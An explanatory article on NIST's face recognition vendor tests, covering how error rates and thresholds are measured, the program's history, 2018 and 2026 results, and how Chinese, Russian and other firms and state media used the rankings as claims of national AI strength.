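# What government testing of face recognition teaches about comparing AI capability between rival nations

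## How biometric accuracy is measured

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests face recognition software from developers around the world and publishes the error rates of each entry. The program was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Entry is free and open to anyone, and developers never see the photographs on which NIST runs their software. In 2017 NIST held a similar prize competition with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* reports that Yitu Technology, a Shanghai company, won the prize for accuracy in searching a database, and NTechLab, a Moscow company, won the prize for speed. An American agency had ranked firms from two rival states first, and people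 have come to read such rankings as a measure of national strength in AI. They read American firms' results this way too, as in the 2025 Biometric Update headline about a Denver company, *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE*. The meaning of a first place depends on what NIST measured, because a face recognition algorithm has no single accuracy.

### From photograph to decision

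Most face recognition software works in three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The software first detects a face in the image. It then extracts the face's features and turns them into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. Current algorithms do this with a deep neural network, and the template can be very small. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports that the most accurate entry in the 2018 tests produced templates of 1,024 bytes. Finally, the software compares two templates and returns a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the faces are.

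Templates are trade secrets with no common format, so one vendor's software cannot use another's templates. Each vendor also sets its own scale for scores. A score of 0.8 may mean near certainty from one algorithm and very little from another, so nobody can rank the two by comparing their scores.

The operator chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match if the score reaches it. No threshold gets every case right, because the scores of same-person pairs overlap with those of different-person pairs. Ageing and bad photographs lower the scores of same-person pairs, and family resemblance raises the scores of different-person pairs. Identical twins are the extreme case. When Grother and colleagues searched a gallery for people whose identical twin was in it, all five algorithms they tried put the twin at the top of the list in at least 99% of searches.

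A biometric system can admit an impostor or reject a legitimate user, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one error increases the other. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) describes the two extremes. A system that rejects everyone never admits an impostor, and a system that admits everyone never rejects a legitimate user. A bank that doesn't want to annoy customers at its cash machines will set the threshold low, while the operator of a secure building will set it high. The paper also gives figures from a NIST test of voice recognition. With callers on the same handset throughout, systems that admitted 10% of impostors rejected 1% of genuine speakers. When set to admit only 1% of impostors, they rejected 7% of genuine speakers.

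Four error rates describe this trade-off, two for each of face recognition's two tasks. Verification (1:1) means deciding whether two images show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph on the passport's chip. Identification (1:N) means searching a gallery of N enrolled people for the person in an image.

| Rate | Task | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Verification | Share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold |
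| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Verification | Share of comparisons of the same person that score below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Identification | Share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Identification | Share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold |

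FNIR can also be measured by rank. A detective with one photograph from a crime scene has time to look through fifty candidates, so the operator sets the threshold to zero and the software returns the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. FNIR then depends on whether the right person is first on the list, or at least among the top fifty. NIST calls this use investigation. A licensing office that checks thousands of applicants a day has no staff to review such lists, so it needs a threshold that makes the software return a face only when the resemblance is strong.

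A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" cannot be interpreted without knowing the threshold used. Any algorithm can reach an FNMR of zero by accepting everyone. NIST therefore sets the same false positive rate for all entrants, uses whatever threshold produces that rate for each algorithm, and compares how often the algorithms miss true matches. This also allows comparison between vendors that score on different scales.

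The photographs matter as much as the threshold. In tests from 1996 and 1997, Phillips and his coauthors held the false alarm rate at 2%. The best algorithms' false rejection rate was 0.4% for pictures taken on the same day in the same light, 9% for the same day in different light, and 43% for pictures taken more than a year and a half apart. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, but their accuracy still depends on the photographs. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, reviews NIST's results as of April 2023, with FPIR fixed at 0.003. In searches of 1.6 million good mugshots, 45 of 105 algorithms found the right person more than 99% of the time. Only three still did so when the gallery grew to 3 million and the two photographs were taken at least twelve years apart.

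### Why large galleries need stricter thresholds

An error rate that is excellent for verification can be hopeless for a search. Take an FMR of 1 in 100,000. At a passport gate, this means that one impostor in 100,000 would pass with a randomly chosen stranger's passport. Now let the same algorithm, at the same threshold, search a gallery of 1.6 million people for someone who is not in it. The search amounts to 1.6 million comparisons between different people, and the expected number of false matches is

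1,600,000 × 0.00001 = 16.

Every search brings up about sixteen wrong people. To get the FPIR, one needs the probability that a search brings up at least one. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N of them come out correctly is (1 − FMR)^N, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With the numbers above, the chance of a search with no false match is about one in nine million, so FPIR is almost exactly 1. When N × FMR is small, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which makes it easy to calculate the FMR needed for a target FPIR. An operator who wants only one search in a thousand to raise a false alarm in this gallery needs an FMR of 0.001 / 1,600,000, or about one in 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times stricter than the setting at the passport gate.

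How strict an operator's match threshold has to be depends on the staff available to review matches. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and whose reviewers each get through ten cases an hour. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.024, the office has 240 false alarms a day, which take 24 staff hours to review.

The formula simplifies in two ways. Some algorithms use an index instead of comparing the search image with each enrolled face, or adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so their false positives need not grow in proportion to N. Some strangers also look more alike than others, which the formula ignores. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) makes the expected number of false positives depend on how many people in the gallery belong to the searched person's demographic group,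 and on how often the algorithm confuses people within that group and across groups. The sixteen false matches are an average over a particular population, and for some people the number will be far higher.

A stricter threshold causes more misses. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) reports 2010 tests in which algorithms searched 1.6 million police photographs. At a threshold that produced one false candidate for every two searches, the most accurate algorithm found 89% of the people it should have found. At one false candidate for every ten searches, the best hit rate was 85%, achieved by a different vendor's algorithm.

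By 2018 the two ways of counting gave very different results. Microsoft's best entry searched a gallery of 12 million people and failed to put the right person first in only 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that held FPIR to 0.001, the same algorithm missed 15.8%. In nearly all of the extra misses, the right face was still first on the list but scored below the threshold. Microsoft had led when only rank counted, but two Chinese entries, from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and from Yitu, beat it at the same FPIR, missing 10.7% and 12.4%. So which country had the best algorithm in 2018 depended on whether the user wanted a list for a detective or an automatic alarm. Yitu had won its prize the year before for the lowest FNIR at this same FPIR.

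A large gallery makes automatic decisions hard, but it reduces accuracy only modestly when a human reviews the list of candidates. As the gallery grew from 640,000 to 12 million, the rank-one miss rate of the Microsoft entry rose from 0.27% to 0.45%. The increase was small because a stranger must outscore the right person to take first place, and few strangers do.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluations

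All the figures so far come from stored photographs and may not carry over to an airport or a police station. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield recall in *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing* that the Biometric Consortium, a US government forum, was already asking in 1994 why performance in the field differed from performance in the laboratory, "often by orders of magnitude".

The standard division of biometric tests into technology, scenario and operational evaluations comes from a paper by Phillips and colleagues. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) adopted the division for British government testers and explained what each type can show. In 2007 an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-2, set out methods for technology and scenario evaluations, which together make up the large majority of biometric tests.

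A technology evaluation, such as FRVT, compares algorithms by running them all on the same stored data. The collection can include millions of people, and the tester can repeat the test exactly. The data must be sequestered, meaning that only the tester sees them. Otherwise, as Phillips and his coauthors warned, the test measures only how well someone can tune a system to a particular data set. They also wanted the images to be of the right difficulty, a principle Mansfield and Wayman called the "Three Bears" rule. A test can't distinguish good systems from better ones if the images are so easy that all scores are near 100%, or so hard that every system fails.

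A technology evaluation leaves out everything around the algorithm, including the camera, the lighting, the traveller who looks at the floor and the officer who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues said in their report on the 2010 round that they had not measured how long people take at a camera or how often the attempt succeeds, and that this information would be needed for passport gates. They were more confident about police searches, where they expected their results to be "closely predictive" of any near-term deployment. That seems reasonable for the search itself, since the test images came from real bookings, but it does not extend to the human reviewer or to other kinds of photograph. NIST's results also cover only the algorithms that developers choose to submit. The 2018 entries were prototypes, and several companies that claimed to have face recognition did not take part,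 nor did most of the universities active in the field.

A scenario evaluation tests complete systems, including their cameras, with volunteers in a mock-up of a real use, such as a door to a secure room. It can establish whether a technology is mature enough for a class of applications. Comparisons are looser than in a technology evaluation because each system takes its own pictures, and the results are repeatable only as far as the tester can control the setting. A small fingerprint test in the paper by Phillips and his coauthors illustrates how much image capture matters. Four people each enrolled all ten fingers and tried every finger on every account, making 1,600 attempts. False rejection rates ranged from zero to 44%. The variation came from failures to get a usable scan, and the person with the worst images had the most rejections.

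An operational evaluation measures one system in one place with the people who actually use it. Its results come closest to what a buyer wants to know, but they generalize worst, because no two sites are alike and nobody records all the differences. Errors are also harder to count than in a laboratory, where the tester knows who is in each picture. At a border, an impostor who gets through does not report the error, so the rate of false matches may be impossible to measure. Operational results are also scarce. Vendors and their customers do some of this testing but mostly keep the results private, and as of 2023 the Bipartisan Policy Center found no independent body that conducted such tests across a range of settings and published the results.

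An international ranking of face recognition firms nearly always comes from a technology evaluation. It is good evidence of which submitted algorithm makes fewer errors on a given kind of photograph at a given threshold. It does not measure whether a country's police or border guards identify people better, which depends on cameras, databases and staff.

### The program from FERET to continuous testing

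NIST's tests grew out of a military program. Until the early 1990s, research groups tested their algorithms on their own small collections, typically reporting more than 95% correct recognition on fewer than 50 people, so their results could not be meaningfully compared. In September 1993 the Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office of the US Department of Defense started the Face Recognition Technology program (FERET) to fund algorithms, collect a common database and run independent tests. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* reports a database of 14,126 images of 1,199 people and a total cost of over 6.5 million dollars. The first test, in August 1994, used a gallery of 316 people, and the second, in March 1995, used a gallery of 817. In the third, in September 1996, each algorithm had to match 3,323 images against 3,816, or about 12.6 million comparisons. Phillips, who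 had been FERET's technical agent, later brought its methods to NIST when he moved there.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* lists the rounds that followed. The first, in 2000, combined a technology evaluation with a usability test of products for access control. The second was a response to the USA Patriot Act of 2001, in which Congress ordered NIST to test biometric systems as part of a plan to use them at border crossings. NIST's team tested 14 products at a naval base in Virginia in July and August 2002. The main data set contained 121,589 images of 37,437 people, according to Route Fifty's *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003). According to Route Fifty's *Who is It?*, these were photographs of Mexican visa applicants, and matching each against all the others took some 15 billion comparisons.

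NIST reused the same visa photographs in its 2006 and 2010 rounds, which gives an unusually clean measure of progress. At an FMR of 0.001, the best algorithm's FNMR fell from 0.2 in 2002 to 0.026 in 2006 and 0.003 in 2010, or from one genuine pair in five wrongly rejected to about one in three hundred. Comparisons across different data sets are much less reliable. At most thresholds, algorithms missed roughly twice as many people in a new set of mugshots assembled for 2018 as in the older set from the 2010 and 2013 rounds. The older set was easier because NIST had used a face detector to remove images without a face, and the detector had also removed many badly exposed photographs.

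In the 2010 round, called the Multiple-Biometric Evaluation, NIST first had algorithms actually search a gallery; earlier testers had simulated a search by adding up one-to-one comparisons. The next round ran from July 2012 to the end of 2013. In February 2017 NIST stopped testing verification in fixed rounds and began accepting new algorithms continuously. The program also grew to include software that analyzes pictures without identifying anyone, for example by estimating a person's age or judging the quality of the picture. In 2023 NIST split the program in two. Verification and identification continued as FRTE, and the image-analysis tests became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE).

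## NIST's continuing test of face recognition algorithms

According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST stopped testing in fixed rounds two to four years apart because the technology was improving so quickly that companies asked for more frequent tests. It now posts results within weeks of a submission. The order of the best algorithms can change several times a year, so a first-place ranking means little without its date.

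NIST says the tests are meant to help US government and police agencies determine where and how they can best use the technology, and to guide future research. It does not list comparing countries as a purpose.

### One submission from start to finish

A company that wants NIST to test a new search algorithm must first submit the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), signed by a person who can commit the company and by a person who knows the software in detail. The company mails the paper originals to NIST with the signers' business cards attached. The signers accept that NIST will publish all results under the company's name. The company can withdraw without being mentioned in the final report only if it does so before NIST receives its software.

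The company's engineers then fit the algorithm to NIST's programming interface, a fixed set of C++ functions. One function takes an image and must return a template even if the software finds no face in it. NIST's test program calls these functions in the same way for every entrant. The engineers compile the code into a library, a "black box" that NIST can run without seeing how it works. The package also includes the trained neural network as fixed data. NIST agrees to protect the library as a trade secret, not to share it without permission, and to use it only for the agreed test.

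Before sending the library, the company runs it on a validation package that NIST supplies. NIST later repeats the run on its own computers and checks that the templates and scores are identical. NIST says this is to make sure the software behaves the same in both places. The validation images need not resemble the test images, so they are no use as practice. Finally, the company encrypts and signs its submission and gives NIST a download link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) sets out the same steps for a related test on video.

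NIST processes entries in the order they arrive. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists the stages as validation, timing, full evaluation, report and publication. An entry must complete each stage to reach the next. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops, sends the developer a diagnosis and asks for a new version. It may also announce that it received the software and that the software could not complete the test.

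The software may not learn from the test images or contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt to open a network connection, it stops all of that organization's tests, deletes the organization's test reports and may disclose the violation. The ban on connections protects the whole testing program as well as the individual result, because software with a network connection could send the secret photographs to its developer.

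Developers have to wait between submissions. The interval was 120 days at the start, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, sets it at four calendar months for both verification and identification. According to the FAQ, the limit is meant to save computing time and to slow the rate at which developers can tune their software to the test data. Developers can still tune, because one that used every opportunity since February 2017 could have entered the verification track nearly thirty times by the autumn of 2026, learning its error rates on each type of photograph every time.

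NIST updates its report whenever a new algorithm completes the test, so each result appears next to those of competing algorithms. Each algorithm also gets a report card. ID Tech Wire reported that by 2024 these cards included figures on how a low threshold can shorten the list of candidates a human has to review.

The main results pages list only each developer's two most recent algorithms. Under this policy, NIST (2020) dropped older entries from five developers in its March 2020 verification report, among them NTechLab, the Moscow company that had won a prize in 2017. NIST archives the old reports but does not normally run old algorithms on new photographs. NIST acknowledges in its FAQ that a developer's older algorithm may be better than its newer ones and still not appear on the main pages. The table therefore compares current entries, which may not be the best each company has submitted.

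### The photographs

The largest image set consists of American police mugshots. Most show the face from the front in reasonable light, and many measure 480 by 600 pixels. Police also took the webcam images during detention, using a cheap camera on a flexible mount. These measure only 240 by 240 pixels, and many have low contrast, heavy compression or a face turned away from the lens. For the 2018 study, NIST added 2.5 million pictures taken by photojournalists and amateurs, along with 90,000 faces cropped from surveillance-style video.

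Visa photographs are easier because they roughly follow an international standard for passport pictures. NIST often compares them with photographs of another type, since a passport gate must also compare different types of photograph. NIST's label "visa-border" means that a visa photograph is compared with one taken at a border crossing, and "visa-kiosk" means that it is compared with one taken at a kiosk. For a 2021 study that simulated boarding an aircraft, NIST used airport photographs from the US Department of Homeland Security. The people in the collections range in age from a few months to at least 90 years.

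When NIST assembled the mugshots for its 2018 test, it tried to remove all profile views and close-ups of tattoos. Some profile views remained, and Microsoft's algorithms very often recognized the people in them anyway. By February 2023, NIST was ranking algorithms on profile views as a separate category.

Faults in the image set also affected the scores. Grother and colleagues reported a rank-one miss rate of 0.45% for Microsoft's best 2018 entry, and a corrected rate of 0.27%. NIST (2021) later removed many unsuitable images, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Removing them lowered every algorithm's miss rate, although no algorithm had changed.

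Wrong labels can also distort false positive rates. Grother and colleagues suspected that a few people in the older mugshot set appeared under more than one identity. If an algorithm correctly matched such a person to the second identity, NIST would count a false positive. They suspected this because the older set, though otherwise easier, produced more misses than the new one at very high thresholds. The duplicate identities would explain those misses, because keeping the measured false positive rate low would require a threshold high enough to exclude these correct matches.

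NIST closed its face and iris tests in August 2025 to install new computers and add new image sets, and planned to reopen them on 8 September, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). New photographs make it harder for developers to tune their software to the old ones. They also interrupt the historical record, because NIST normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on the new photographs.

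### The 2018 identification study

NIST IR 8238, published by Grother and colleagues in November 2018, gives the most detailed account of progress in face searching. The study covered 127 algorithms from 45 developers, nearly all of them companies. Its main dataset held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Developers could submit up to seven algorithms and had two opportunities to do so, in February and June 2018. NIST gave them technical feedback after each.

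For each algorithm, NIST enrolled galleries of between 640,000 and 12 million people, then ran about 154,000 searches for people who were in the gallery and 331,000 for people who were not. Many academic benchmarks omit the second kind of search and count only how often the right person is the top match. Grother and colleagues criticized this because most real searches include people who are not in the gallery.

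To measure progress, NIST also rebuilt the image set from its previous round and repeated the old test exactly, with a gallery of 1.6 million. The table gives the lowest miss rate for each year.

| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) |
| Right person not first | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) |
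| Right person not above a threshold that gives an FPIR of 0.001 | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) |

The report's headline was that the best algorithm now made 20 times fewer misses in searches that produce a list for a human to review. For searches with a strict threshold, the improvement was about sixfold. That was still much larger than the gains of the previous three years, when NEC, the Japanese company that led the field, had cut its misses by about 30% and other active developers had cut theirs by around 10%. Progress was also broad, with at least 28 developers having an algorithm that beat the best one from 2013.

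NIST credited the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, which had replaced or absorbed the older methods. These networks learn from examples which features of a face stay the same when the pose, lighting or expression changes. Researchers first trained them on photographs of about ten thousand people, and later of about ten million. The networks learned to tolerate bad photographs, which is consistent with NIST's finding that the best algorithms coped well with poor images. But NIST tested sealed software libraries and could not experiment on their contents. Its explanation relies on published research on the new methods, and the test itself confirms only the size of the improvement.

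The study also found that developers' miss rates in the same task ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, and NIST wrote that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed". Between February and June, some developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five. NIST saw this as a sign of continued rapid progress, but feedback after the first phase may also have helped, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

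Ageing changed how the algorithms ranked. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. When the photographs were two years apart, the algorithm from Megvii, a Chinese company, failed to return the right person as the top match 0.94% of the time, compared with 1.01% for a competitor, ISystems. After 18 years, Megvii's miss rate was 11.1% and ISystems' was 4.0%, so a buyer's choice between the two would have depended on how long it kept photographs. Microsoft had the lowest miss rate throughout, rising from 0.32% to 1.6%.

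Developers submitted another 90 algorithms at the end of October 2018. In NIST IR 8271, an update published most of a year later, NIST (2019) found that at least 5% of images produced scores too weak to separate a true match from a false one, compared with at least 10% in the first report. A human still had to decide those cases. NIST also announced that it would update the identification results continuously, as it already did for verification.

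### Standings in August to October 2026

According to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, its latest algorithm ranked first in August in every type of mugshot search, including the gallery of 12 million, and in visa-border searches. The company reported visa-border errors more than 40% below those of its 2025 entry. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that six months earlier, in February, QazSmartVision, from Kazakhstan, had the lowest miss rate in several categories, with software it had submitted at the end of 2024.

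The leading vendors are close in accuracy. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported in August that the gaps were narrowing and that vendors now competed on scalability, profile matching and real-world performance.

The gap between two leading algorithms can be very small. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that in February 2023 Idemia found the right person in 99.88% of searches of the 12-million gallery. In the 154,000 searches of the 2018 design, that rate would produce about 185 misses, and a rival with 99.87% would have about 15 more. If NIST drew a fresh sample of similar photographs, chance alone would typically move a count of 185 up or down by about 14. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all algorithms search the same photographs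 and hard photographs tend to lower every algorithm's score. Still, no police force would notice the difference, which is also much smaller than the correction of 0.18 percentage points that NIST applied to Microsoft's result in 2018.

Verification scores have also moved closer together. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a Biometric Update article on the March 2026 results, counts more than 350 algorithms in the verification track. Iris ID, a newcomer, got its best rank, 112th, in comparisons of two border photographs. Even at that rank, its algorithm wrongly rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that lets through one impostor in a million.

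Different developers lead on different image sets. In February 2023, Idemia led on the gallery of 12 million mugshots and NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. CloudWalk led on profile views, visa-border and visa-kiosk searches, and SenseTime on webcam images. Verification rankings in 2026 also varied by image set. In March, an updated algorithm from Denver-based ROC was in the top ten for several image sets but 14th when the person in the visa photograph had turned 45 degrees or more from the camera. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) again reported different leaders on different benchmarks.

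Improvement also varies by task. One vendor reported in 2025 that its new version made 6.9% fewer errors than its predecessor when comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs, and 66.6% fewer in searches with full profile views. Either figure could be used to measure the company's progress over that period.

A single new developer can change how a whole country appears to rank. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose quickly in the identification table in September 2026 after a strong debut in verification. The algorithm or the skill behind it probably existed before NIST tested it, but a reader who took the table as a measure of national strength would have had to conclude that the United States had improved a good deal within weeks.

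In October NIST tightened entry to the identification track by requiring new participants to meet a minimum standard of accuracy in verification first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). NIST had already said in 2019 that developers had to demonstrate high accuracy in verification before they could enter. A search of millions of faces takes far more computing time than a comparison of pairs, and an algorithm that fails at comparing pairs will not succeed with a large gallery. But the threshold also keeps weak newcomers out of the identification table, so the average entry will look better than the industry's average product, and a count of each country's entries will leave out firms that failed to qualify.

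### Why the results are credible

A vendor that tests its own software can choose easy photographs, pick a convenient threshold and withhold a bad result. NIST prevents this by holding the photographs, setting the same false positive rate for everyone and publishing all the results. Every library runs behind the same interface on the same kind of computer, so a difference in scores reflects the software and not the skill of the people who installed it. NIST doesn't train face recognition algorithms, so it has no product competing in the test.

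NIST keeps its test photographs secret, but developers can find out what type of images they are. The standard for visa pictures is public, and NIST points developers to a public sample of mugshots. A developer can therefore legitimately train for the kind of image that NIST uses, which may even help a customer with similar images. It can't memorize the test faces from NIST's files, because it never receives them. NIST also tests on pictures from child-exploitation cases, which developers in most countries cannot legally possess.

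Because NIST keeps the test data secret, outsiders cannot check the labels. Nobody but NIST could have found the T-shirts and tattoos in the mugshot set. To the program's credit, NIST found such errors itself, published them and corrected the results. The agreement allows it to rerun a submission when it discovers a mistake, and it has the submitted libraries it needs to do so.

A developer that leads on several sets of photographs and in successive updates has shown more than one with a single good result, which might come from luck with one set. NIST also repeated its 2013 test in 2018, which ruled out the possibility that the new algorithms did better only because they were given easier photographs.

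NIST publishes results under the developer's name, which makes failures visible. A company can't enter anonymously, see a poor score and withdraw. But it can test privately first and submit only when it expects to do well, and it can move a poor result off the main pages by submitting twice more. Readers may also learn little from a name, because an almost unknown company can meet NIST's requirements of an organizational email address and a "non-trivial web presence".

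NIST warns that the entries are prototypes from research laboratories, and under the agreement they need not be in commercial use or for sale. Even within one company, accuracy can differ greatly between versions. NIST (2020) compared two NEC algorithms in its February identification report. One prepared templates much faster but missed twenty times as many people. A customer with millions of photographs to process might well want the faster one. In 2018, Grother and colleagues advised prospective users to check whether an installed algorithm was older than the prototypes in the test, and to ask the supplier for the latest version.

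## Chinese and Russian firms at the top of an American ranking

Yitu sent NIST its first verification algorithm in May 2017, three months after continuous testing began, and led the table by that summer. Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test* credited it with first place in four categories. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) lists 32 algorithms and seven columns of error rates for August. Yitu led four of the columns, and two Russian companies led the others, NTechLab with two and Vocord with one.

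The Face Recognition Prize Challenge ran from June to September 2017. NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017* counts 41 algorithms from 16 developers, which did not include Microsoft or the Chinese firms SenseTime and Megvii. For the largest prize, $25,000, the algorithms searched for faces from surveillance-style video among 691,282 portraits. Yitu won with a miss rate of 20.4% at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. NTechLab, a Moscow company, won the prizes for verification and speed, although it wrongly rejected 22% of genuine pairs of press photographs. In the searches, it put the right person first more often than Yitu did, but with scores too low to clear the threshold. If NIST had judged the searches by rank, as a detective would, NTechLab would have won all three prizes. Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge*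 nevertheless called Yitu's win "a key milestone for the Chinese AI industry".

In June 2018 Chinese and Russian developers held the top five places in verification. Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard* lists them in order as Yitu, the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), NTechLab, Vocord and Megvii. The ranking was based on three columns, two for visa photographs at different thresholds and one for mugshots, so it counted visa photographs twice and left out press photographs.

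In November 2018 Chinese entries took the top five places. China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, lists two algorithms from Yitu, two from SenseTime and one from SIAT. Megvii came eighth, according to an article by Lee (2018) headlined *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* ("... Chinese AI algorithms continue to lead the world").

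### The error rates behind the ranks

Yitu's first lead was very small. In August 2017 it wrongly rejected 3.3% of genuine pairs of visa photographs at an FMR of one in a million, and Vocord rejected 3.4%. NIST had on the order of 10,000 such pairs. With exactly 10,000, Yitu would have missed 330 and Vocord 340, and a count of that size typically varies by about 18 by chance. At a looser FMR of one in 10,000, Vocord would have missed 130 and Yitu 210, a much larger gap in the other direction. Yitu's first place on selfies meant even less, because that set contained fewer than 500 people and first and sixth place differed by about one person.

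By November 2018 Yitu was well ahead on visa photographs. The table shows the share of genuine visa pairs that each algorithm wrongly rejected. The rates for Yitu's leading algorithm come from Biometric Update's *YITU holds on to place atop NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. Its rivals' rates come from the April 2019 edition of NIST's report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which still listed many entries from 2018.

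| Developer's 2018 entry | FMR of 1 in a million | FMR of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yitu | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| SenseTime, better entry | 0.92% | 0.30% |
| SenseTime, other entry | 0.98% | 0.35% |
| SIAT | 1.26% | 0.39% |
| Megvii | 1.45% | 0.36% |
| NTechLab | 1.45% | 0.24% |
| Vocord | 1.55% | 0.25% |

Yitu made fewer than half as many errors as SenseTime at the strict threshold, a difference too large to be due to chance. It had also cut its own error rate from 3.3% to 0.4% in fifteen months. The order below Yitu was much less certain. SenseTime's two entries differed by six pairs in 10,000. NTechLab and Vocord both beat SenseTime at the looser threshold, so whether Chinese firms took all the top places depended partly on how readers of NIST's results weighted the two thresholds.

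In April 2019, which firm ranked first depended on which photographs were used. NIST had just replaced its mugshots with a set that had more reliable labels and covered 17 years. Grother and colleagues described the column that includes ageing over this long period as the most important in the table.

| Photographs | FMR | Lowest miss rate | Yitu's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 1 in a million | Yitu, 0.26% | 1st |
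| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | VisionLabs, 0.41% | 4th, 0.66% |
| Press photographs | 1 in 200 | Innovatrics, 1.53% | 28th, 2.28% |
| Child-exploitation cases | 1 in 100 | Megvii, 30.1% | No result |

VisionLabs, founded in Russia, took the first two places on mugshots. Ever AI, an American company, came third with 0.63%, three pairs in 10,000 ahead of Yitu. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, led on press photographs. A newspaper could have used the same report to announce a Chinese, Russian or European victory.

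### How companies and state media used the results

The Xinhua story said Yitu had won "the top prize" for the third consecutive time, although the ongoing test has no prizes. CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, ran the same text as *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018). According to the South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech*, Chinese suppliers and state media presented the rankings as proof of China's prowess in the field.

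Others exaggerated the claim when they repeated it. Xinhua had correctly reported five algorithms from three developers. Feng (2018), in *Yitu Won the Global Facial Recognition Competition for the Third Time, Consecutively*, and the South China Morning Post both described them as five Chinese companies. One of the three developers, SIAT, is a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not a company.

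Wu Shuang, a scientist at Yitu, told Xinhua that a machine could now recognize every individual "almost error-free on a scale of ten million samples". A verification result cannot support this claim. Feng appears to give an FMR of one in ten million, ten times stricter than the figure Biometric Update reported. Even at that rate, about 63% of searches for someone not among ten million faces would return at least one wrong person. NIST's identification study of the same month did include searches on this scale, and Yitu's miss rate of 12.4% at a strict threshold was among the best but far from error-free.

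Coverage of Yitu's 2017 win, and Lee's and Feng's articles a year later, also described the test as the "official guideline" for US government purchases. NIST contradicts this at the front of its reports, where it states that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement. A Yitu spokesperson gave a more defensible reason to value the test, telling Kaye in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence* that the industry recognized NIST's results as "golden standards" because the testing was strict.

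Companies elsewhere advertised in the same way, and NIST reported results in so many categories that a good developer could usually find one in which it led. Identity Week's *Camvi claims first place in NIST face recognition test* reports that Camvi, an American firm, ranked first among 56 companies on press photographs in the November 2018 results. NEC announced first place among 49 organizations in the 2018 identification test, according to Identity Week's *NEC face recognition technology ranks first in NIST test*. NEC also said that its error rate on pictures taken ten years apart was a quarter of the runner-up's. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, alluded to his company's high NIST ratings in a December 2018 speech.

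### From the best companies to the best country

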